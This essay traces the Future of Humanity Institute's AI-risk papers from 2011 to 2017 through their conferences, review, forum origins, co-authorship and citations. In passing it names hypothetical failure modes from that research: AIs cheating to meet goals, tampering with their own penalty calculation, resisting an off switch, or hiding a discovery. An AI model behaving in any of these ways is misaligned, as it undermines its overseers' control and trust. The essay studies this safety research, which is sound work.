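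Anyone attending AGI-12 could also attend AGI-Impacts, the FHI meeting, for free, according to ILLC's *News and Events*. Müller writes that the AGI researchers suggested linking the two events, and that the vast majority of their roughly 150 participants also came to the FHI meeting. Many people in the audience therefore hoped to build the machines that worried the speakers.

In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) calls AGI-Impacts the first conference on the risks of AI. FHI had already held an AI conference in January 2011, so whether the claim is true depends on how much of that meeting was about risk.

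FHI's staff ran AGI-Impacts. The call for papers, Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, names Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg as organisers. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists the same people except Ó hÉigeartaigh, who, according to Müller, handled the practical arrangements. Müller and Bostrom ran the academic side. The money came from a European network for research on cognitive systems and robotics and from an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens.

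The organisers advertised their call on LessWrong, on the AGI researchers' mailing list and on a website for philosophers. They asked for an abstract of 400 to 800 words by 31 August and promised an answer by 30 September. They asked authors to write with "the maximal amount of rigour that is possible for the subject area".

The call also announced a $1,000 prize, funded by the Singularity Institute, for the best paper from either conference on how to give an AGI a safe design or safe goals. Bill Hibbard, who was not an FHI author, won it with a paper from AGI-12 rather than from FHI's own meeting. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, describes him as an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

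Hibbard had some ties to the institute, however. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports both the prize and his appointment as one of the institute's four new research associates. MIRI's *Four Articles Added to Research Page* (2013) explains that he became an associate during the conference, after writing the paper. But a public dialogue with Muehlhauser had partly inspired the paper, which also built on one of the institute's own papers. The institute was rewarding an independent scientist for work close to its interests. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, wrote that people had largely forgotten the paper since, though he was pleased to find similar ideas in a new book by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley.

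### The special issue

FHI had arranged for a selection of the papers to appear in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. Müller reports that the organisers accepted 11 of 39 submissions (28%) after double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier also gave invited keynote talks.

Nine of these 13 possible articles arrived in time and passed a further review by Müller, and the journal published them in 2014. One was Omohundro's keynote, and the other eight came from the 11 reviewed submissions. Most of the nine were about risks, so Müller dropped the word "impacts" from the title.

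Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence's *Risks of General Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the contents, with the number of times readers had opened or downloaded each article by 9 June 2015:

| Authors | Subject | Institution | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Why harmless goals can make an AI dangerous | Neither | 17,559 |
| Armstrong, Sotala, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Five famous AI predictions | FHI and Singularity Institute | 702 |
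| T. Goertzel | The path from specialised to general AI | Neither | 194 |
| Brundage | Limits of programming ethics into machines | Neither | 526 |
| Yampolskiy | AIs that satisfy their goals by cheating | Neither | 144 |
| B. Goertzel | A design for keeping goals stable during self-improvement | Neither | 52 |
| Potapov, Rodionov | Learning values from more mature systems | Neither | 97 |
| Kornai | Whether a rational AI must come to understand morality | Neither | 62 |
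| Sandberg | Ethics of copying brains into software | FHI | 2,020 |

Three of the 12 authors worked at FHI (Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg), one had worked at the Singularity Institute (Sotala), and eight belonged to neither. Two of those eight are borderline. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists Roman Yampolskiy's employer as the University of Louisville, but his co-author was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which put its name on the paper. Miles Brundage was at Oxford by 2017. Counting Yampolskiy with the institute and Brundage with Oxford still leaves half of the 12 from elsewhere.

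Two years later Müller wrote that readers had downloaded papers from the issue about 20,000 times in its first year. Omohundro's keynote accounts for 82% of the views in the table, so the download figure is a poor measure of interest in the other articles. The journal had a modest impact factor of 0.527 for 2013, meaning that its articles from the previous two years averaged about half a citation each that year.

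The publisher suggested turning the issue into a book, and Müller added two chapters. Dewey wrote one on how to reduce the risk if AI improves very quickly. J. Mark Bishop wrote the other, arguing that people have no good reason to fear extinction from AI and should worry about its military uses instead.

### Did Oxford review its own papers?

The arrangement is open to criticism because FHI staff organised the meeting, an FHI philosopher chose the articles, and two of the nine articles came from FHI. All three FHI authors in the issue are listed as organisers in the call.

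There is good evidence that outsiders had a real chance of acceptance. More than two thirds of the submissions were rejected, and seven of the nine articles had no FHI author. András Kornai's article came from a research group on language technology in Hungary, as SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013) records. Kornai also disagrees with FHI's director, Bostrom, who had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Kornai thinks that a sufficiently rational and autonomous agent must come to understand what is moral. Armstrong criticised an argument by Omohundro, one of the meeting's two keynote speakers. An organiser who only wanted support for FHI's views would probably have chosen different articles.

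Müller also asked whether rigorous work on the subject was possible at all, since nobody knew what form a general AI would take, and warned that such efforts might "look more like theological speculation" than science. He noted that none of the authors used the word "singularity", which he thought was largely discredited among academics. Only one of the 39 submissions had it in the title.

But the review was less strict than you would expect from the acceptance rate. Reviewers had a month and saw only abstracts of at most 800 words, so they could judge whether a topic was promising but not whether the finished argument was right. The anonymity was also imperfect, because any reviewer who read LessWrong could have guessed who wrote Armstrong's abstract. He had posted his results on AI predictions there on 17 August 2012, two weeks before the deadline, and he later spoke on the same subject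 at the meeting.

Müller doesn't name the reviewers, explain how they handled the organisers' own submissions, or say how many submissions came from Oxford. It would look quite different if FHI's staff had two out of two abstracts accepted rather than two out of ten.

The full articles seem to have had even less outside scrutiny. Müller mentions only his own review of them, for which he used software that detects plagiarism and authors' reuse of their earlier texts. Part of Armstrong's article matched a LessWrong post almost word for word, so either the software missed this or Müller did not count a forum post as an earlier publication. The journal accepted the article four weeks after receiving it, with the mistaken claim about experts still in it, possibly without any independent referee having read it.

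The special issue is therefore reasonable evidence that people outside FHI wanted to work on these questions and could publish on them, but only weak evidence that anyone independent had verified what FHI's own authors wrote.

### From Oxford to AAAI

FHI expected to hold another winter conference two years later, according to *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. By then its researchers were submitting papers to meetings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main academic society for AI. Dewey published *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, a paper on designing rewards, at an AAAI spring symposium in 2014. Armstrong's paper on value selection went to AAAI's workshop on AI and ethics in Austin in January 2015, as did *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with three MIRI researchers.

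Toby Walsh, a computer scientist from Australia, edited the workshop's papers. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 of them in its entry *AAAI Workshop*. Going by their titles and authors, five were about controlling advanced AI: the two that Armstrong wrote or co-wrote, and one each by Hibbard, Sotala and the physicist Max Tegmark. The other nine covered subjects such as robots in ethical dilemmas, AI and jobs, and teaching ethics through science fiction.

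The University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, an account by a speaker who worked on ethical robots, says the Austin workshop was meant to bring together a range of people, from those concerned with how society uses AI to those trying to make AI behave ethically. Some of Armstrong's listeners there wanted to know how a robot should behave now, whereas his earlier audience in Oxford already thought human-level AI was worth discussing.

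The next year's workshop, in Phoenix, had weaker ties to FHI and MIRI. According to dblp's *AAAI Workshop*, its proceedings had 11 papers and seven editors, including Walsh, Russell and Moshe Vardi, none of whom worked for either institution. MIRI's Jessica Taylor wrote one of the papers, and Soares co-wrote another. Sotala and Yampolskiy also contributed, but Armstrong did not. Walsh, the workshop's chair, gave a talk entitled "Why the Technological Singularity May Never Happen", though many of the safety papers he included treated the singularity as a serious possibility.

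Organisers spoke at their own meetings here too. Walsh and another editor, Benjamin Kuipers, were both on the programme, Kuipers with a talk on ethics for robots. FHI was following ordinary practice when its staff spoke at AGI-Impacts. It was more unusual that nearly all the organisers of the Oxford meeting came from one small institute.

AAAI's workshops were not necessarily stricter. Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, describe them as "an informal setting" for exchange. They report that the ethics workshop had seven talks and six posters, but not how many submissions it rejected. AAAI held 15 workshops that year and 16 the year before (*Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series*, 2015). Workshop papers had not passed the review for AAAI's main conference.

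Not every speaker in Phoenix got there by submitting a paper. The afternoon was for recipients of the Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants, which Elon Musk funded with $10 million. These speakers had mainly been selected when they applied for the grants. Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) shows Fallenstein, Christiano and Sotala among them, alongside university researchers such as Russell, Percy Liang and Manuela Veloso. Albrecht and colleagues credit Richard Mallah, of the workshop's organising committee, with arranging the afternoon.

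### UAI and after

The bigger change came in 2016, when Orseau and Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents* at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), a main conference rather than a workshop. Its reviewers read full papers, and most were specialists in probability and machine learning. They could judge the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa without an opinion on superintelligence, because they only needed to know the two algorithms, which every specialist in reinforcement learning does.

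Armstrong's earlier papers had been much harder to check. A reviewer in 2012 could ask whether a discussion of AI predictions was sensible, but had no theorem to test. To get expert review, Armstrong and Orseau had to choose a question narrow enough for experts to check. Their theorems do not settle whether a far more capable machine would let people switch it off, the question that had interested Armstrong since 2010. His broader work didn't change in the same way. The paper on low impact became public a year later with its penalty formula still reversed.

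Other people were soon judging and writing such papers. In 2016 Soares presented work on value learning at a workshop on ethics for AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, the workshop's organising committee included Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford but not at FHI. "The Off Switch", by Russell and two Berkeley colleagues, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, was on the programme of the 2017 AAAI workshop in San Francisco. AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* lists six organisers, two of them from Oxford, Paula Boddington and Brundage.

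In 2018 the subject got its own full conference, on AI, ethics and society. Müller and Levinstein were on the 44-member programme committee of AIES (2018), along with Russell, Walsh and Krakovna.

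## How many Oxford papers began as posts, and who wrote them together?

Of 28 FHI papers on AI risk from 2011 to 2017, at least five and perhaps seven followed a post, and Armstrong was an author of all seven. His AI papers are the easiest to trace because he posted so much under his own name. For most of his colleagues' papers, nobody has established whether a post came first, so his record doesn't show that FHI's work on AI generally began on LessWrong.

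### The papers

The Future of Humanity Institute kept a long list of its publications, on subjects from memory in the brain to vaccines. The table includes every research paper on that list from 2011 to 2017 with one of these main subjects:

- whether or when machines could match people
- what harm advanced AI might do
- how to control it
- how people should manage its development

Reports, chapters and preprints count as research papers, but books, book reviews and editors' introductions do not. The table also includes three of Armstrong's 2017 papers that the list omits.

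Each paper counts once, under the year it first came out. Counting every entry would make the total too high. One page of search results from the Future of Humanity Institute lists the race model three times, as a 2013 report, as a forthcoming journal article and as an article accepted by that journal in 2015.

"Post first" means an author had already posted a central idea or result on the forum. "Alongside" means an author was posting on the subject while the project was under way. "Unknown" means there is no good evidence either way.

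| Year | Paper | Authors | Published in | Earliest related post | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Machine Intelligence Survey | Sandberg, Bostrom | FHI report | – | Unknown |
| 2011 | Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI | Armstrong | Conference volume (2013) | About 2011 | Alongside |
| 2012 | Thinking Inside the Box | Armstrong, Sandberg, Bostrom | *Minds and Machines* | About 2011 | Alongside |
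| 2012 | The Superintelligent Will | Bostrom | *Minds and Machines* | 30 April 2012, by Armstrong | No post found |
| 2012 | How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence? | Shulman, Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | – | Unknown |
| 2012 | How We're Predicting AI | Armstrong, Sotala | Conference volume | 17 August 2012 | Post first |
| 2013 | General Purpose Intelligence | Armstrong | *Analysis and Metaphysics* | 30 April 2012 | Post first |
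| 2013 | Racing to the Precipice | Armstrong, Bostrom, Shulman | FHI report; *AI & Society* (2016) | After the report | Paper first |
| 2014 | The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions | Armstrong, Sotala, Ó hÉigeartaigh | *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* | March 2013 | Alongside |
| 2014 | Who Knows Anything about Anything about AI? | Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Book chapter | – | Unknown |
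| 2014 | Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification | Bostrom | None listed | – | Unknown |
| 2014 | The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Book chapter | – | Unknown |
| 2014 | Why We Need Friendly AI | Muehlhauser, Bostrom | *Think* | – | Unknown |
| 2014 | Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle | Dewey | AAAI symposium | – | Unknown |
| 2015 | Motivated Value Selection | Armstrong | AAAI workshop | By October 2012 | Post first |
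| 2015 | Corrigibility | Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong, Yudkowsky | AAAI workshop | 2010 | Post first |
| 2015 | MDL Intelligence Distillation | Drexler | FHI report | – | Unknown |
| 2016 | Safely Interruptible Agents | Orseau, Armstrong | UAI conference | – | Unknown |
| 2016 | Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence | Müller, Bostrom | Book chapter | – | Unknown |
| 2016 | Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development | Bostrom | FHI report; *Global Policy* (2017) | – | Unknown |
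| 2016 | Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence | Bostrom, Dafoe, Flynn | FHI website | – | Unknown |
| 2016 | Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff | Dewey | Book chapter | – | Unknown |
| 2016 | Energetics of the Brain and AI | Sandberg | Sapience Project | – | Unknown |
| 2017 | Low Impact Artificial Intelligences | Armstrong, Levinstein | Preprint | Early 2012 | Post first |
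| 2017 | Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles | Armstrong, O'Rorke | Preprint | 2010, in a comment | Post first |
| 2017 | "Indifference" Methods for Managing Agent Rewards | Armstrong, O'Rorke | Preprint | 2010 | Post first |
| 2017 | When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? | Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe, Zhang, Evans | Preprint | – | Unknown |
| 2017 | Trial without Error | Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller, Evans | Preprint | – | Unknown |

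Seven papers are classed as "post first", three as "alongside", one as "paper first" and one as "no post found". The other 16 are unknown. Two of the seven "post first" verdicts are doubtful. Armstrong's method of indifference appeared on the forum long before *Corrigibility*, but no one has shown that the five requirements the paper tests it against did too. The only forerunner of the 2017 Oracle paper is a 2010 comment that lacks the paper's reward rule.

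Armstrong has 13 papers in the table, and between 38% and 54% of them followed a post, leaving aside his two unknown cases. For the institute as a whole, the share is 25% (7 of 28) if none of the 16 unknown papers began on the forum and 82% if all of them did, which is too wide a range to be useful. The true figure is probably near the low end, because several of the 16 are surveys or policy papers by people who posted much less than Armstrong.

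### Order and origin

*The Superintelligent Will* is the clearest case of an idea that went from a paper to the forum. Bostrom published it in May 2012 and called his claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently the "orthogonality thesis". The earliest related post found is Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, dated 30 April 2012. Armstrong already used Bostrom's term there, so he had presumably read a draft or heard about the paper at work.

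Armstrong then wrote a longer defence of the thesis. He posted the whole draft, *General purpose intelligence*, on LessWrong, written as an academic paper, and asked for advice, including on style. He asked readers to tell him if he had left them out of the acknowledgements. He aimed the draft mainly at philosophers who assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right morality by itself. He would count the paper a success if it made them argue for this instead of taking it for granted.

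When a journal accepted the paper, he posted the final text for people to criticize and cite because the printed issue was still some time away. In one of its thought experiments, someone orders people to design an algorithm that nobody will ever use. They will receive great goods if they succeed and die if they fail. A commenter objected that this combined a threat with an offer, which could matter a lot depending on whom it was addressed to. The objection came too late to change the article.

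*General purpose intelligence* therefore counts as "post first", although its main thesis came from Bostrom's paper. The verdicts record which text appeared first, but the idea may have started elsewhere, often in a conversation at the office.

### The technical reports

FHI's numbered reports are a poor substitute for such a table. Its archive contains nine from 2008 to 2013, and Armstrong wrote or co-wrote five of them. Only three of the nine are directly about AI: Armstrong's report on indifference, the race model, and a poll of people who attended FHI's conference in January 2011. A fourth, on copying a human brain into software, is borderline.

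Of Armstrong's other three reports, one is about how to make decisions when there may be several copies of you. Another is about situations in which any one of several people can act alone and impose the result on everyone. The third, which he wrote with Sandberg, is about whether someone could survive forever by making backup copies.

Their answer is that the number of copies only has to grow logarithmically, which is very slowly, provided that the copies' fates are independent. Suppose each copy has a 50% chance of destruction every year, and the survivors restore the number to at least 2 log₂ *t* at the start of year *t*. The chance of losing every copy in that year is then at most 1/*t*². Starting with two copies in year 2, the chance of surviving forever is at least

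(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

Even in year 1024, this takes only 20 copies.

The archive has 11 reports from 2011 to 2017, and four of them qualify for the table. The others include reports on insurance models and on when to spend money on reducing risks. Oxford's copy of the list, also from the Future of Humanity Institute, omits the race model and one of the 2012 reports. A reader relying on it would credit Armstrong with three of seven reports up to 2013 instead of five of nine.

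### How many posts became papers?

Tracing finished papers back to earlier posts is bound to make the forum look productive, because it leaves out the posts that never became papers. A better way to measure how often posts became papers is to start with a list of posts compiled before anyone knew which ones would.

Armstrong made such a list in March 2015. MIRI had sponsored him to spend two days alone thinking of ways to control AI, and he produced sixteen ideas. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong (2015) picked out seven as the most important or developed. They include "intelligence modules" and a design for a "satisficer", an AI that stops once a result is good enough. He soon added a note that he had "big doubts" about two of the seven, including the satisficer. Going by the titles, none of the sixteen had become a paper of its own by the end of 2017, though parts of them may appear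 in later work.

He first wrote down eight objections that usually defeat a new proposal, such as that the AI is much smarter than people or that it can manipulate them, and then tried to overcome as many as he could. One reader replied that an idea may still be worth having even if there is a valid objection to it, because if designers combine several such ideas that fail for different reasons, the AI has to get past all of them. So an idea could be useful even if it never became a paper.

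Another reader proposed subtracting a measure of the AI's power from its utility. Armstrong replied that this would certainly not work as stated but might point to something interesting. A third reader thought such an AI might discover a cure for cancer and keep it secret, because telling anyone would have too large an effect. Armstrong said he was looking for ways around that kind of obstacle, and that April he posted one, the asteroid plan with two AIs.

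Armstrong kept using *New(ish) AI control ideas* as an index for new ideas. A later copy of the page records 137 links from other posts. Excluding repeated titles, the index itself and two posts from after 2017 leaves 126 posts, nearly all presumably his. Over the same period, he published four of the papers in the table. If each had come from a single post, about 3% of the posts would have become papers.

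That figure is too low, because the papers combined material from several posts. A generous estimate would include every post on the same subjects, going by the titles and the index's headings. Eight posts on low impact, two on Oracles and 17 on indifference or corrigibility make 27, or 21%. Many of these probably contributed nothing to a paper, so the true share is lower.

About half of Armstrong's papers followed a post, but at least three quarters of the indexed posts led to none of his papers in those years. Someone who read only the papers and their forum drafts would greatly overestimate a post's chances of becoming a paper. Readers' votes were also a poor guide to which posts would become papers. The first post about the asteroid scored 11 points, while a post on "self-referential convergence criteria", which has no matching paper, scored 26.

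The share is somewhat too small because the count stops at the end of 2017. In October 2017 Armstrong posted "Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever...", and in 2018 he and Sören Mindermann published a paper on why simplicity is not enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents. Judging by the titles, the post and the paper are closely related.

The dates in the index are not always reliable. It dates 28 posts to the same 63 minutes on 2 June 2017. Armstrong evidently copied these from another site, so they are older than their dates suggest. Such errors could hide cases where a post came before a paper, but are unlikely to create false ones.

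### Who wrote with whom

The same 28 papers show who worked together. In a co-authorship network, every author is a point, or node, and a link joins two authors if they wrote at least one paper together. A paper with two authors makes one link, a paper with five makes ten, and a paper with one author makes none. The table gives 25 authors and 39 links. These are the authors with more than one paper:

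| Author | Papers | Written alone | Different co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Bostrom | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Sandberg | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Evans | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Dafoe | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Yudkowsky | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shulman | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sotala | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| O'Rorke | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dewey | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Armstrong or Bostrom wrote or co-wrote 22 of the 28 papers, but they worked together on only two, the Oracle article and the race model. Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe, who joined FHI later, have many co-authors mainly because both worked on a survey with five authors.

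One can see how much depended on Armstrong by removing all his papers and counting what is left. The same count without Bostrom's papers gives a comparison.

| Papers included | Papers | Links | Authors in the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2011–2015 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| Without Armstrong's | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Without Bostrom's | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| All, 2011–2017 | 28 | 39 | 23 |
| Without Armstrong's | 15 | 24 | 15 |
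| Without Bostrom's | 17 | 28 | 9 |

Up to 2015, Armstrong was in three quarters of the pairs of co-authors. In the other four pairs, Bostrom wrote with Sandberg, Shulman, Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser. None of those four wrote with each other.

By 2017 the network looks much less dependent on Armstrong, mostly because of two papers that Evans wrote with others that year. Without Armstrong, 24 of the 39 links remain, but 16 of these come from those two papers. If the papers are excluded, only 8 of 23 links remain without him. The largest group shrinks to nine people without Bostrom, because Evans's group is connected to the older authors only through a policy paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. This result is not very robust, since it depends on that one paper.

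Armstrong's share also depends on which papers are counted. Evans wrote two papers with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on inferring people's preferences from what they do. The table leaves out both papers because they are mainly about people, but a reader could reasonably count them as AI safety, which would make Armstrong's share smaller.

### Links to MIRI and DeepMind

FHI researchers wrote at least eight of the 28 papers with someone who had worked for the Singularity Institute or MIRI. These co-authors include Shulman, Sotala, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace. Armstrong and Bostrom each co-wrote four of the eight, including the race model, which they worked on together. Neither co-wrote the 2017 survey by Grace and four others. Without Armstrong's papers, the two groups would still have been connected, but not through Soares, Fallenstein or Sotala.

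The collaboration was also wider than the table suggests. In 2016 Levinstein and Soares wrote a paper on decision theory, and Jan Leike wrote one with Taylor and Fallenstein on how agents can learn about each other. Neither was mainly about AI risk. There were also financial links, as MIRI sponsored the retreat and hired Armstrong to write *Smarter Than Us*, a short popular book. A co-authorship network would not show the link through the book, because Armstrong is its only author.

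Orseau, who wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Armstrong, is the only author in the table from DeepMind. In its *Annual Review 2016*, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described "a series of internationally recognized papers" from a stronger collaboration with DeepMind and called this paper the most notable. Orseau also wrote at least one other paper with a researcher on FHI's list, Leike, and two others. It presents a method for choosing actions under uncertainty and is too general for the table. FHI would therefore have had a link to DeepMind even without Armstrong, though the table would not show it.

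### What the bylines leave out

Ten of the 28 papers have a single author and so add no links to the network, even if colleagues helped with them. Dewey has no links and Christiano does not appear, although both helped Armstrong with his work on reduced impact. A link can also exaggerate a collaboration. Sotala is linked to Ó hÉigeartaigh through the 2014 article on predictions, though he apparently wrote little of it.

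The order of names also doesn't show who did most of the work. Armstrong is listed first on eight of his ten joint papers, but six of those eight list the names alphabetically.

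## Whom did the papers cite and thank?

The references and acknowledgements in Armstrong's papers give Yudkowsky and others from the Singularity Institute a good deal of credit, but rarely name LessWrong readers from outside that institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, even those who had criticised his drafts.

### The Oracle article

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom list the same 38 references in the preprint and journal versions of *Thinking inside the box*. They wrote or co-wrote eleven of these works, including eight by Bostrom. Yudkowsky wrote six of the other 27, and nobody else from outside the team appears more than once.

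Yudkowsky's six texts are a book chapter, four web documents and a page of the LessWrong wiki. The chapter is a general account of why advanced AI could be dangerous. Two of the web documents, apparently versions of the same text, are about friendly AI. A third is about "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. The fourth describes his 2002 box experiments, in which he played a confined AI. The wiki page is about the paperclip maximiser, an AI that ruins the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. The Oracle article credits this page to Yudkowsky, although other people could edit the wiki.

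Yudkowsky's chapter, his most academic text on the list, appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which FHI's director, Bostrom, edited with Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press.

Three more references have ties to the Singularity Institute. Shulman's paper on AI drives was on the institute's website. The institute also published Peter de Blanc's paper, though it looks like an ordinary preprint in the list. A note in the article cites that paper for its attempt to formalise what happens when an AI's picture of the world changes. The third, on the economics of minds that run as software, was on a university website, but one of its four authors, Anna Salamon, worked at the institute. With Yudkowsky's six, these make nine of the 27 outside references, or a third.

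Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also thank 13 people, including Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman, Hanson, Evans, Ord and Katja Grace. Ord was one of the four authors originally planned, and Grace later found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's data on experts. They don't describe what any of the 13 did, so readers can't tell large contributions from small ones.

### Four papers compared

Armstrong gives only three references in his 2010 report on indifference, and he thanks nobody. He cites Yudkowsky's chapter and the unfinished Oracle paper, both for the point that an AI threatened with explosives may take control of the detonator. He cites Omohundro for the claim that an AI will most likely have a utility function.

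In his 2015 paper on value selection, Armstrong again cites the chapter, along with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for the general problem of controlling AI. He also cites *Corrigibility*, which he and Yudkowsky wrote with Soares and Fallenstein, for objections to indifference. He thanks 17 people. Five had worked for the Singularity Institute or MIRI (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares, Muehlhauser and Sotala), and most of the others were his colleagues in Oxford. Only Yudkowsky, Ord and Hanson also appear in the Oracle article's acknowledgements.

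In their 2017 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein cite Yudkowsky's chapter as the source of the "Friendly AI" approach, which tries to specify in detail what a safe AI must do, and then explain that they will try something different. They cite the chapter again for the view that designers must define an AI's terms correctly, a requirement they think their own method can avoid. The only other work by Yudkowsky they cite is a paper on logic he wrote with Christiano and two others, which they use for the idea that a reasoner can make estimates about its own estimates. They don't thank anyone in the paper.

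The table counts every work that each person wrote or co-wrote, so a joint paper can appear in more than one column. The last column adds web pages that appear only in footnotes.

| Paper | References | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Armstrong | Yudkowsky's share | Share including footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, 2010 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| Oracle AI, 2012 | 38 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
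| Value selection, 2015 | 18 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11% | 23% |
| Low impact, 2017 | 13 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15% | 10% |

The shares show no clear trend, and the lists are so short that one more reference to Yudkowsky in 2017 would have raised his share to 21%. The kind of work cited changed, however. Five of the six Yudkowsky texts cited in the Oracle article were web pages, but the later reference lists include none. *Superintelligence* probably explains part of this change, because after 2014 an author could cite one university press book for most of the basic arguments.

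The 2015 paper cites four web sources in footnotes that are missing from its reference list, and three of them are Yudkowsky's. One is his page on the box experiments. Another is the LessWrong post on the conservation of expected evidence, from which Armstrong took the name for his main condition. The third is a MIRI draft on how an AI can keep its goals stable, evidently an early version of a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Armstrong names Yudkowsky only for the box experiments. Counting the footnotes raises Yudkowsky's share of the paper's sources from two of 18 to five of 22.

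In the 2017 paper, counting the LessWrong posts cited in footnotes has the opposite effect, raising Armstrong's share from 15% to at least 35%. There are seven such posts, and Armstrong and Levinstein identify five of them as Armstrong's.

Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper on AI drives are the only works that all four papers cite. Omohundro was at neither institution, so comparing only Bostrom and Yudkowsky would leave him out.

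### Oxford work in MIRI's references

Authors at the Singularity Institute also cited work from Oxford. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argue that human values are too complex to write down for a very powerful AI. They cite more than 180 works, mostly in philosophy and psychology. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote seven of these, including an FHI report on copying a human brain into software, and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote five. None is by Armstrong, whose report on indifference was two years old by then. That report is about controlling an AI whose values nobody understands, so Muehlhauser and Helm had no particular need for it.

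Yudkowsky seems to have influenced the paper more than Bostrom did, although Bostrom ranks higher by this count. Muehlhauser and Helm often cite Bostrom for terms, such as "superintelligence", or for questions they set aside, such as what to do in an infinite universe. Yudkowsky supplied the proposal they consider most fully, which is to build an AI that does what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They quote his 2004 description at length and place the proposal in a family of theories that philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had developed by the 1980s.

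MIRI's technical research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is a more direct test because it covers some of the same problems as Armstrong's papers. It lists 56 references. MIRI published 14 of them, and Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote six. Four are from Oxford: *Superintelligence*, the Oracle article, Armstrong's paper on value selection, and a doctoral thesis on moral uncertainty by William MacAskill, whom the Oracle article thanks under his earlier name, Will Crouch.

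Four out of 56 is only 7%, but most of the agenda is about logic and decision theory, and FHI had published little on either. In the part about AI systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes, three of the seven works cited are from Oxford. Soares and Fallenstein credit Armstrong with indifference, which they call a partial solution. They cite his forthcoming 2015 paper for it, though he had published the idea in 2010, so a reader might think it was new.

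The agenda also contains a citation error. For more on corrigibility, Soares and Fallenstein refer readers to "Soares and Fallenstein (2015)", but the only matching work in their reference list is about reasoning under logical uncertainty. They almost certainly meant *Corrigibility*, which is missing from the list. Armstrong and Yudkowsky, who worked on that paper together, therefore each lose a citation.

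### Credit that the counts miss

Each work in a paper's reference list counts once, however often the paper cites it. Soares and Fallenstein cite *Superintelligence* at least eleven times, on subjects from the definition in their first paragraph to the ethics of giving a few people control over a powerful AI. It counts the same as another work in their list, Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay arguing that no machine could play chess.

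Counts also miss people who influenced a paper by arguing against its ideas. Armstrong and Levinstein answer part of Yudkowsky's 2012 criticism of reduced impact, but both of their references to him are about other points.

Christiano and Dewey are similar cases. Both helped with the posts on reduced impact, but the 2017 paper cites each of them once, for something else: Christiano for the work on logic and Dewey for an earlier paper on learning values. Someone who knew only the reference list would correctly conclude that both had influenced Armstrong, but would be wrong about how.

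The papers don't credit lesser-known commenters. In 2013 a reader warned that an AI might tamper with its own penalty calculation. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss this problem without citing a source, though Armstrong may have thought of it independently.

A clearer example is in the 2015 paper, where Armstrong writes that "it was occasionally suggested" that designers make an AI believe nobody will ever press its off button, and gives two reasons against this. A LessWrong commenter had proposed much the same thing in 2010. Armstrong's wording suggests he had heard the idea from several people, and he may not have remembered who they were.

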